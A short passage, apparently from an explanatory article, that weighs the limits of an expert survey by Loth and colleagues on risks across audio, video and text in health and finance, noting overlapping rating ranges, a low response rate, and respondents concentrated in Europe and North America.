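The two ranges overlap slightly, and Loth and colleagues report more overlap within each subject. In health, the ranges for all four media overlap. In finance, audio is not clearly ahead of video or text. Overlap doesn't prove that the ratings are equal. Comparing each expert's own ratings of the four media would be a more sensitive test, but the researchers reported only averages and ranges.

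Loth and colleagues contacted 454 people, of whom 11.9 per cent responded, and those already worried may have been more likely to reply. About 91 per cent of respondents worked in Europe or North America and none was based in Africa or Latin America, although several of the operations Anthropic described targeted African countries. The survey closed in March 2026, before most of the midterm adverts appeared.
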